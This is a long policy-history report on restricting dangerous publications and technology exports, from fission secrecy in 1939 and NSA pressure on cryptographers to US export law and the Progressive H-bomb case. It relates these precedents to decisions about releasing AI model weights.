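# Precedents for restricting dangerous publications and technology exports

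## What kinds of restriction are there, and what counts as success?

Governments, scientific journals, companies and individual researchers have long tried to keep dangerous knowledge and technology from spreading. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* describes how Britain banned the export of machinery for making cotton, wool, silk and linen in the eighteenth century, and how prominent Americans, encouraged by Alexander Hamilton, tried to get around the bans. Later attempts covered nuclear physics, encryption, satellites, influenza research, software flaws and computer files for making guns, and in 2026 the US government extended restrictions to AI models.

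These attempts all involve much the same decision. Someone has a result, design or program that they think others could use to do harm, and must decide whether to release it, usually knowing that nobody can recall the copies. AI developers face this decision over model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the weights and the model's architecture together make up the entire working model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and its developer cannot take it back. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights, lets people send questions over the internet, and can cut users off. The AI company Anthropic cut users off in June 2026 after a US export directive barred foreign nationals from two of its models. Doing so may not fully undo the release, because users who have collected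 enough answers can train another model on them, a practice called distillation.

People on both sides of such decisions cite history. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and held back the weights of its larger versions, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The phrase comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker before telling the public (this is now usually called coordinated disclosure). OpenAI's critics drew on the same field, arguing that attackers would build their own model anyway, that defenders needed something to study, and that secrecy was poor protection. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, described this borrowing from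 computer security and doubted that it was safe. A software maker can often fix a flaw within weeks, but nobody can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Uranium enrichment is a precedent that favours secrecy. Publishing research on it in the 1960s, they argue, would have helped countries to build bombs and done almost nothing to protect anyone from them.

### Five instruments

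The word "restriction" covers at least five instruments, which differ in who decides and when.

| Instrument | Who decides | When | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary silence | The author or developer | Before release | Conscience, reputation, agreement among peers |
| Prepublication review | A funder, employer, journal or agency | Once the work exists, before it appears | A contract, a grant condition, an editor's refusal |
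| Classification | A government | Often when the information comes into being | Security clearances and criminal law |
| Export licensing | A government, usually case by case | Before the item or knowledge passes to a foreigner | Fines, prison, loss of the right to export |
| Penalties after publication | A court | After release | Damages, fines, prison |

OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 was voluntary silence, which bound only OpenAI. Prepublication review binds people who have agreed to it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the US government's compilation of its rules, includes the example of a scientist whose Department of Energy grant requires the department's clearance before publication. According to the Code, publishing without clearance does not bring the paper under the export rules, but it can lead to sanctions under other laws.

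Classification mostly covers information that a government produced or paid for. In the United States, nuclear weapons information is a major exception. The Atomic Energy Act has a category called Restricted Data that covers this information no matter who produced it. Under the "born secret" doctrine, it is secret from the moment it exists.

Penalties after publication can deter the next person, but they can't retrieve what was published. A government that wants to stop the first release needs a prior restraint, a legal order that forbids publication before it happens. In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of speech limits such orders. It is unclear how far that protection would extend to AI. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any scheme for licensing them should carry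 First Amendment safeguards either way.

Governments can also combine these restrictions. In *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, set out several options for restricting model weights: a ban on wide distribution, export controls, licences for firms that receive the weights, limits on who may use a hosted model and for what, or a compulsory staged release in which access widens as the developer learns about the risks.

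### Ideas, instructions, files and objects

How well any of these instruments works depends on what it restricts. An idea, such as the news that a certain method works, can be passed on in a sentence, but whoever hears it still has to develop the method. Instructions save much of the thinking but don't supply tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. Using a physical object takes less skill, but somebody has to carry it across a border, where an officer can seize it.

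A working file is a difficult case because it is nearly as ready to use as a physical object and as easy to copy as an idea. Seizing one copy leaves any others available.

The form of a release also affects who benefits most from it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to have discovered it themselves. A strong scientific insight helps capable groups that had narrowly missed it. Code is more useful to less skilled people, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. Weights matter most to people who could not afford to train the model. Publishing a paper but withholding the weights therefore mainly restricts poorer groups and does very little to restrict a well-funded rival.

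### How US export law works

An export control requires a government licence before goods, software or technical knowledge pass to foreigners. The United States keeps two main lists of controlled items. The Munitions List names military items, which the State Department licenses under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Control List names mainly dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses these under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

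Nearly everything on the Munitions List needs an export licence, whatever the buyer plans to do with it. Under the EAR, whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. Almost all American goods are "subject to the EAR", which means only that the Commerce Department has jurisdiction over them. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an exporter needs a licence only where another part of the rules requires one.

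A licence gives a particular exporter advance permission to send particular items to a particular recipient. The exporter applies to BIS. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application and have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If they disagree, the decision can be escalated through three committees to the President. An exporter can appeal against a denial on grounds of foreign availability, and officials may reverse it if buyers can readily get a comparable item in sufficient quantity from a non-US source. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, taking an average of 62 days each, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. An individual who breaks the rules can face a criminal penalty of up to $1 million, 20 years in prison or both for each violation.

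The rules also cover disclosures inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to an engineer who is a foreign national, the law treats this as an export, called a deemed export, to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The company needs a licence if sending the same material to that country would need one. Technology counts as "released" if inspecting an item reveals it, or if someone discloses it in speech or writing. The rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and according to BIS's *Deemed exports* it does not apply to permanent residents of the United States. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed-export applications in 2019, 4 per cent of all applications submitted, and that about 44 per cent of the 1,320 concerned Chinese nationals.

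The system deliberately makes a large exception for published information. Unclassified technology and software are no longer subject to the EAR once someone has made them available to the public without restrictions on passing them further. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* lists open libraries, unrestricted subscriptions, conferences and public websites among the ways to do this. The ITAR exempt the "public domain" in a similar way, in a definition that begins with newsstands and bookstores, as Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* sets out. Without the EAR exclusion, every journal with foreign readers would be an exporter. The exclusion also means that an engineer may need a licence to email a controlled design to one colleague abroad, but may not need one to post the same design publicly.

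The Commerce Department has made two exceptions to the export-rule exemption for published material, both for material that can be used directly as a tool. Published encryption software stays under the rules unless it meets extra conditions, although a printed book containing the same source code is exempt. Files for producing a gun, or its frame or receiver, also stay under the rules when someone posts them online in a format ready for use in a machine tool or a 3D printer.

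Open-weight models seem to fall outside the EAR under the wording of the exclusion, at least where the developer lets users pass the weights on. Hosted models don't fit the categories well, because a user sends a question and gets an answer without ever seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. The Harvard Law Review essay finds it "a considerable stretch" to call that a release of the model's technology.

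### Four yardsticks

People who argue over whether a restriction "worked" often mean different things by the word. Four measures cover most of these meanings, and a restriction can do well on one and badly on another.

Denial is the strictest standard of success, meaning that the people the restriction was meant to stop never got the information or technology. Delay is a weaker standard, measured by how much later they got it than they would have without the restriction. They would often have had it sooner than the people keeping the secret like to think, because attackers may find it on their own (independent rediscovery) or learn it from one another.

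Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers who are deciding whether to publish to set aside the familiar excuse that somebody else will publish soon anyway, and to ask instead what policy they would wish the whole field to follow. That is sensible advice for making the decision, but it does not help in judging a past case, because if a second group did publish a month later, the first group's silence delayed publication by a month.

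The third measure of success is whether a restriction makes a dangerous capability harder or more expensive to acquire, or leaves fewer actors able to acquire it. A restriction may fail to stop a state with its own laboratories and still stop many groups that have none. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a restriction only by whether it stops the most capable adversary, but much of the historical argument does this.

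The fourth is damage to legitimate users. A two-month wait for a licence may hardly trouble a buyer of machine tools, but it is a long time for a programmer who wants to send a fix to a colleague abroad. For restrictions on model weights, NTIA lists slower research on safety and bias, less outside scrutiny of advanced models, and the loss of talent and investment to countries with looser rules. It adds that the size of these harms depends on how broad the restriction is, so narrow and broad rules should be judged separately.

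### Two traps in the record

Failed secrets leave evidence such as leaks, lawsuits, indictments and memoirs, while a secret that held may leave none because outsiders never learned it existed. Any collection of well-known cases therefore overrepresents failures, and nobody can say by how much. It would be just as wrong to count every case with no known leak as a success, since perhaps nobody wanted what was being kept secret.

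Official accounts do not settle whether export controls work. In its report for 2025, BIS credits the controls with keeping sensitive items from reaching "parties of concern". The same report describes a March 2026 indictment accusing three people of conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. BIS also counts 65 criminal convictions in the fiscal year, but the number of evaders who were not caught is unknown.

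A restriction can be useful even if it only delays access, so a leak or a successful copy doesn't prove that holding back was pointless. In 2019, two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that partial publication was futile. They did show that OpenAI could not deny the model to people with their skills. But their copy only establishes when the delay ended, and the value of the delay depends on what other people did with the time.

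Suppose a locksmith discovers a trick that opens every bank vault of a certain make. Thieves will discover it themselves in three years and then empty the vaults. The locksmith tells the manufacturer in confidence, and the manufacturer can design and fit new locks in two years. If she publishes the trick today, thieves will empty the vaults two years before the new locks are ready, but if she keeps it secret, the new locks will be in place a year before thieves learn it. The delay saves everything in the vaults even though the secret eventually gets out.

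Now suppose that no better lock is possible. If the locksmith keeps the trick secret, the robbery happens in the third year instead of this year, and the owners lose the same money. Having the money for three more years is worth little compared with the loss, unless they use the time to move it somewhere else. (If thieves could take only a little each year, three years without theft would be a real gain with or without a new lock.) The outcome is just as poor if a better lock is possible but the locksmith hides the trick from the manufacturer too, because then nobody starts work on the new lock.

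Software makers can often write a fix in weeks and send it out automatically, so a short, confidential delay can give them time to protect users completely. By contrast, in 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that offices, hotels and apartment buildings use, and wrote that no simple and completely effective countermeasure existed other than giving up master keys. Keeping the weakness secret for another three years would have helped building owners only if they had changed their locks in that time.

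## Can researchers hold back dangerous results by agreement?

Scientists can withhold dangerous results without a law if enough of them agree to. Physicists tried this in 1939, when they saw that uranium might be used to make a bomb. American cryptographers tried a milder version in the early 1980s, under pressure from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own.

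The physicists' first attempt to hold back results by agreement failed, but a second succeeded a year later. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs both attempts from private papers and interviews.

### Szilard's appeal and the French refusal

In nuclear fission, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and releases energy. If each split also releases enough neutrons, they can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about a chain reaction since 1933, before anyone knew of an element that would sustain one. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. The idea of scientific secrecy was also foreign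 to them.

News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris. According to Weart, he wrote that perhaps physicists should take steps to prevent publication, and that he would cable if the Americans agreed on any. Szilard remembered being firmer. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled telling Joliot-Curie that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. On 4 February Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie and mentioned that he was working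 on fission, but said nothing about secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

The Columbia physicists found the same thing that month, and Szilard persuaded Fermi to have the *Physical Review* delay their papers. When the French paper appeared, Fermi argued that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would decide whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought that if the Americans kept withholding their results, the French would have to agree to withhold theirs, because otherwise only the Americans would be able to read the other side's work.

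At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a group in Washington promised to cooperate. Szilard's friends had also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers.

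The French knew little of this support. As far as they could tell, two refugees loosely attached to Columbia were proposing an unprecedented pact, and they did not expect everyone to keep it. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle. His group also needed money to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb, and they feared losing that money if others published first. They doubted that manuscripts passing among four countries would stay out of Germany. They had also seen an American news release that wrongly said the Washington group had already announced what the French had found. The Washington group had in fact seen a different, harmless kind of neutron. In early April Joliot-Curie cabled that he would publish.

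The official American history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945), attributes Joliot-Curie's refusal more simply to a letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart's longer list of reasons is more convincing because it draws on the cables and the French group's recollections. In either account, an apparent American breach gave Joliot-Curie a reason not to trust the pact.

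His group's next paper, published on 22 April, gave the number of neutrons released per fission as between three and four. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, physicists wrote separately to the education ministry and the war office. Official research followed in both countries, and Weart thinks the paper may have encouraged Soviet research too.

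One refusal was enough to defeat the plan because anyone could pass on the number of neutrons in a sentence, and a competent physicist who read it knew what to try next. Once the French had published, the Americans could no longer protect the secret by staying silent, but they could still lose credit for their work, so Columbia released its papers. Szilard's idea of holding out until the French gave way might have worked over a longer period, but his colleagues had no reason to risk losing credit while they waited.

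### Breit's committee

The outbreak of war in September 1939 led scientists in Britain, France and Germany to stop publishing on fission, but Americans mostly carried on. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors in February 1940 and persuaded a few colleagues to do the same. When he asked the government to help, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard thought withholding papers would harm young physicists more than established ones, so he proposed a fund to compensate them.

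In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton predicted that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that would itself undergo fission. He was one of the people Leo Szilard persuaded to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process Turner predicted but had not seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

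By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already setting up a review system through the National Research Council. He asked journal editors to send him papers on fission that might be dangerous to publish. He mailed each paper to a small subcommittee and then told the editor whether to print it. The subcommittee cleared some papers as harmless and held back others, which only a limited number of researchers could see. Breit told authors he expected to publish their work eventually, with its original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. A parent committee covered other fields of military interest.

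The Smyth Report calls the arrangement "very successful in preventing publication" and stresses that it was voluntary. Weart agrees that within weeks Breit had brought American fission research under complete censorship, more than a year before the United States entered the war. Fermi later remarked in a speech that physicists, not generals, had started the secrecy (quoted in Mark and Scher 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reports a less favorable assessment by the researcher Katja Grace, who found that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success, though his efforts probably helped bring about the later censorship.

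Breit had several advantages that Szilard had lacked in 1939. German troops were overrunning France, and even reluctant scientists now felt, as Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote to him, "essentially on a war basis". Few laboratories could do the important experiments, and their papers went to a handful of editors, so Breit didn't need a promise from every physicist. An editor could stop a paper even if its authors had missed its significance, as McMillan and Abelson had. Breit also spoke for a national scientific body, and the same referees judged every author's papers. According to the Smyth Report, war work soon absorbed most American physicists and reduced the number of papers reaching the committee almost to nothing. After that, most secrets were kept within government projects.

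### Did the missing graphite figure mislead Germany?

The most famous success claimed for the scheme concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but he agreed when George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, asked him too.

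German physicists later made their own measurements, decided that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, but they never obtained enough of it. Weart wrote that publishing the American figure might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. Mark and Scher quote a similar judgment from Arvin Quist's history of classification.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute the premise that a mistaken measurement turned Germany away from graphite. They translated the German reports and recalculated the results with modern data. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested the purest graphite that German industry made in quantity. They put absorption by carbon at 7.5 millibarns, a unit for how readily a nucleus captures neutrons, and a colleague had calculated that a reactor could tolerate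 at most 7.8. Their figure was more than twice the modern one for pure carbon, which is about 3.2. But their figure for the graphite itself, 9.2, was only about a fifth too high, and most of the graphite's absorption beyond that of pure carbon came from boron.

Bothe had wrongly ruled out boron, but a colleague, Wilhelm Hanle, found it within months. When the German Army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew that Bothe's sample had contained boron. It dropped graphite anyway because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. The Americans had nearly given up on graphite too, until they found an unusually pure petroleum coke (the raw material for graphite) in Pennsylvania. They then used the highest wartime priority to commandeer a manufacturer. Their final product had about a fifth of the neutron-absorbing impurities in the German graphite. Germany had received no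 American petroleum coke since January 1940, and its steelmakers were short of any kind of coke.

On this evidence, the withheld figure mattered much less than the older story suggests. Werner Heisenberg, a leader of the German project, had already predicted an absorption of 3 millibarns for pure carbon, and Fermi's unpublished figure was also 3. Park and colleagues think Fermi got so close largely by mistake, because he had not allowed for impurities in his graphite. Publishing his figure would have cast doubt on Bothe's result for carbon, but Hanle did that anyway, and publication would not have given the Germans cleaner graphite. It might still have persuaded the German Army to look harder for purer material.

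Withholding Fermi and Anderson's result may also have misled friendly researchers in Britain and France. Weart notes that they considered carbon an unpromising moderator, and he thinks the result could have changed the direction of their work too.

### Flerov and the missing papers

The second claimed effect of withholding results is that it warns the other side. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, wanted his country to resume the nuclear research it had suspended in 1941. He noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics and concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin. This account comes from David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, as summarised in The New York Review of Books.

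Others could have noticed the gap. TIME reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship", and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one for lack of new research that was not secret. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, relays a recollection by Igor Golovin, a colleague of Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project. Golovin recalled that Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak had published a discovery about fission, and that the lack of any American response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb. His account comes through several intermediaries, but it fits Flerov's reasoning.

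It is much less clear that Flerov's letter caused the Soviet project. The reviewer doubts that the letter would have made a difference by itself. By the time Flerov wrote, Soviet spies had obtained the MAUD report, in which a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says the report reached Moscow in October 1941 and nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and the head of Soviet intelligence suspected a trap. Stalin then also received intelligence about German work, and in September 1942 he signed an order to investigate a uranium bomb. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, also credit intelligence reports with arousing the Kremlin's interest.

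The idea of a Soviet bomb also predated the clue. Maslov urged a military nuclear programme in February 1941 (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*), though leading Moscow scientists criticised the idea.

Flerov could infer from the missing papers that a project probably existed, but not how to build a bomb. The stolen report was more useful because it contained a detailed technical case, which Kurchatov took very seriously. Published papers could also be more useful than missing ones. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had wondered whether to publish a paper on how much material a bomb would need. He did, and two Soviet physicists relied on it for their own calculations. If Breit's committee had let every paper through to avoid arousing suspicion, it would have given readers like these far more information than Flerov got from the missing papers.

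Researchers who withhold results can easily overlook that a sudden gap in publications is still revealing. It reveals the most to experts who know who used to publish and what they should have found next, and these experts are also the best placed to start a rival project.

### Cryptographers and the NSA

Cryptographers faced a similar choice in peacetime, when a government agency asked them to stay silent. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The NSA acknowledged that they had used no classified material but, according to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), still regarded the technique as classified.

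In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a conference on similar research. He warned that the institute and its authors might be breaking the arms export rules. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters found that he worked for the NSA. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, denied that the agency was trying to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

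Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that he could legally publish and that the university would defend him, but that "we can't go to jail for you". Two of his students had planned to present papers. On the lawyer's advice, Hellman spoke for them while they stood on the stage, because the university could more easily defend a professor. The government took no action.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave officials a stronger power, because it lets the Patent Office order an applicant to keep an invention secret even if the government had no part in making it. Such an order amounts to a prior restraint on the inventor. In October 1977, the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later Davida received a secrecy order, which Wallerstein (1982) describes in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security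 Implications*. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. The Patent Office gave no reason or end date and did not say how he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a voice scrambler. After public protests, officials lifted both orders within the year.

Inman visited Berkeley, Stanford and companies in California to find out why academics cared about encryption. They told him that businesses would need it to protect their computers. He first sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, but Congress would not support it. He then appealed to researchers in public, and in a 1979 speech he denied that the NSA had tampered with the government's encryption standard. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that declassified documents show the denial was misleading at best, since the agency had pressed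 IBM to shorten the standard's keys. Researchers therefore had good reason to be wary of the agency's appeal.

The NSA also had some influence through research grants. When Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of a widely used public-key system, applied for a National Science Foundation grant, the NSA objected that publishing his results could harm national security. It offered to discuss funding him itself, but Adleman feared that his work would end up classified. The foundation funded him in December 1980 on condition that he let it review any potentially classifiable results and wait up to 60 days before publishing them.

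### The voluntary review plan

In 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, a nine-member panel of researchers, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered requiring authors to submit their papers to the NSA, but decided against it. Its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge whether secrecy was necessary. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

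Under the plan the group agreed on in 1981, the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals. It would reply promptly and, as far as it could, explain any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and publishers could ignore the advice.

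Davida was the group's only dissenter. He opposed any restraint, argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge directly useful in real systems, and feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It found national security problems in two, and Wallerstein says both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction. He doesn't say whether the authors changed their papers, so the review altered at most two. Authors who expected an objection could choose not to send their papers to the agency, so the low number doesn't prove that the field was harmless. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, and it might read one too late because journals received manuscripts at the same time.

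The scheme lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. It began too late to hold back the main ideas, which were already in print. Thousands of people had written to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a report on the system that Adleman and two colleagues had devised. The harm that the NSA wanted to prevent was also smaller than it had expected, at least in the early years. Inman said that the researchers' ideas caught on much more slowly than he had expected, so the agency encountered less encrypted foreign traffic than it had projected.

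The cryptographers, like the fission physicists, were a small group: Wallerstein counted a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year. But they had no war to motivate secrecy, and they could not check the NSA's reasons for wanting it. Hellman had once asked NSA staff which topics to avoid, and they would not tell him. Breit's referees, by contrast, were physicists who understood the danger and could discuss it with the authors. A growing number of businesses also needed the cryptographers' research, and withholding it could leave those businesses exposed to theft and fraud.

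According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), conflicts over reviewing research before publication helped prompt a National Academy study, known as the Corson report. The 1982 report recommended keeping most university research open. In an appendix, Wallerstein cautioned that other fields lacked cryptography's small community and an agency expert enough to judge each paper.

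In 1985 the Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which covered federally funded fundamental research, the kind scientists ordinarily publish. Officials who wanted to restrict this research would have to classify it rather than rely on informal pressure. Scientists could still agree among themselves to hold back, as influenza researchers did when they paused work on H5N1 bird flu in 2012.

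NSDD-189 allowed restrictions under existing statutes, including export law. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes how the U.S. government, unable to control cryptographic research, used export controls on encryption products to limit their use abroad and at home.

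## Can a government forbid publication of a secret it never owned?

Admiral Inman had wanted a cryptography law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. That Act goes further than the patent secrecy orders that Davida and the Seattle engineers received, because under its born-secret doctrine, information can be secret without any order. Only one court has ruled directly on whether the government can use this doctrine to stop a publication. The government won at first, then abandoned the case.

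### What the Atomic Energy Acts cover

The army had kept the wartime bomb project strictly secret, and in 1946 Congress had to decide how much of that secrecy to continue in peacetime. Senator McMahon's first draft of the atomic energy bill left basic science free and restricted only "related technical information". Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, writes that the line between the two was hard to draw. Early that year, news broke of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada, and members of Congress worried that the Espionage Act of 1917 was too weak. The final version of the bill controlled nearly all information about atomic energy.

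Congress created a category, Restricted Data, that lets the government forbid publication of secrets it never owned. In 1946 the category covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Congress explicitly added weapon design in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which it amended as recently as July 2024.

Most government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret by default, and officials can only remove information from the category. The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* requires them to do so once they determine that publication would pose no "undue risk to the common defense and security".

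The definition does not mention who produced the data, so a physicist who works out a principle of weapon design at home from textbooks holds Restricted Data. Government lawyers later explained that Congress wanted to keep such information from getting out before officials could assess it. They added that the idea was less surprising when Congress was also creating a government monopoly. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country.

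The Act makes it a crime to "communicate, transmit, or disclose" Restricted Data with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. In 1979 the maximum penalty was ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine, or life imprisonment for someone who intended that result. The U.S. Code also lets the Attorney General seek a prior restraint by asking a court for an order against anyone who "is about to engage" in a violation.

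### How a freelance writer assembled the article

*The Progressive* was a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer, to investigate government secrecy about hydrogen bombs, which are far more powerful than the bombs of 1945. Morland was a former air force pilot who had taken a few undergraduate science courses. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) describes how he spent six months studying the Congressional Record, interviewing Department of Energy officials, visiting weapons factories and museums, and asking physicists whether his guesses were plausible.

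DeVolpi and his three co-authors, who worked at the department-funded Argonne National Laboratory, reviewed Morland's draft for the magazine. None had access to secrets about hydrogen bombs, and they couldn't tell how closely his account matched a real warhead. They found serious technical errors and some plausible ideas that were new to them, but none of the measurements a builder would need. They agreed that only a large, technologically advanced nation could use the draft to build a bomb, and only after spending billions of dollars. Most of them thought publication would be harmless, but George Stanford worried that it would take some of the mystique out of the hydrogen bomb and prompt research that nobody would otherwise have begun.

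Another reviewer, a graduate student, gave his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rathjens urged the editors not to print the article and, when they refused, passed the draft to the Department of Energy. On 27 February 1979 the editors sent the department their final version and asked it to check the facts. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine declined, and the government sued on 8 March. President Jimmy Carter had personally approved the suit, according to *Do You Want to Know a Secret?* (2023), a Bulwark article by Bill Lueders, who later edited *The Progressive*.

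### The mosaic argument

Morland and the editors said that any diligent person could find the same information in public sources. The government's lawyers replied that the article contained a core of information that nobody had published before. They also made what is known as the mosaic argument, that public facts which may be harmless individually can become dangerous enough to censor once an author selects and combines them.

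James Goodale, a lawyer and an executive of the New York Times Company, attacked this reasoning while the case was pending. In *‘Born Classified’* (1979), he pointed out that every invention combines already public facts. If combining them is enough to create a secret, any new idea about atomic weapons in effect becomes government property as soon as someone has it. He added that if an article on the hydrogen bomb was as easy to write as it seemed, plenty of people around the world could write one.

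In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren sided with the government on both points. He found that the article contained concepts "vital to the operation of the hydrogen bomb" that he could not find in public sources. He also thought that putting the public information together took skill, because the author had to recognise what was relevant and ask the right questions. Because his ruling rests partly on unpublished concepts, it doesn't establish that a court may suppress a compilation made entirely of published facts.

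### Warren's reasoning

Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country "to move faster" toward a hydrogen bomb by sparing it some approaches that would fail. He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because a country would still need a large industrial base and many able scientists. He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who left a seemingly elementary step out of their equation for a fission chain reaction, an omission nobody noticed for about a year. The defendants had argued that other countries would get the hydrogen bomb eventually, but Warren replied that the time it took them could matter a great deal.

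He then compared the two mistakes he might make. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct him. If he wrongly allowed it, he could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this the "disparity of risk". He also saw no plausible reason why people needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

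The main obstacle was the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused, by six votes to three, to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Warren held that the government had met this test. He also held that the earlier case was different because the Vietnam study was historical, the government had shown little more than possible embarrassment, and no specific statute had authorised an injunction, whereas the Atomic Energy Act did here.

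Warren's findings fit Stewart's test poorly. He found that the article "could" shorten the time certain countries needed to build a weapon, but the test requires that harm "surely" result. A country that used the article would also still have needed years to build a weapon, so it is hard to call the damage immediate. The size of the possible harm persuaded Warren, but size alone does not meet the test as Stewart wrote it.

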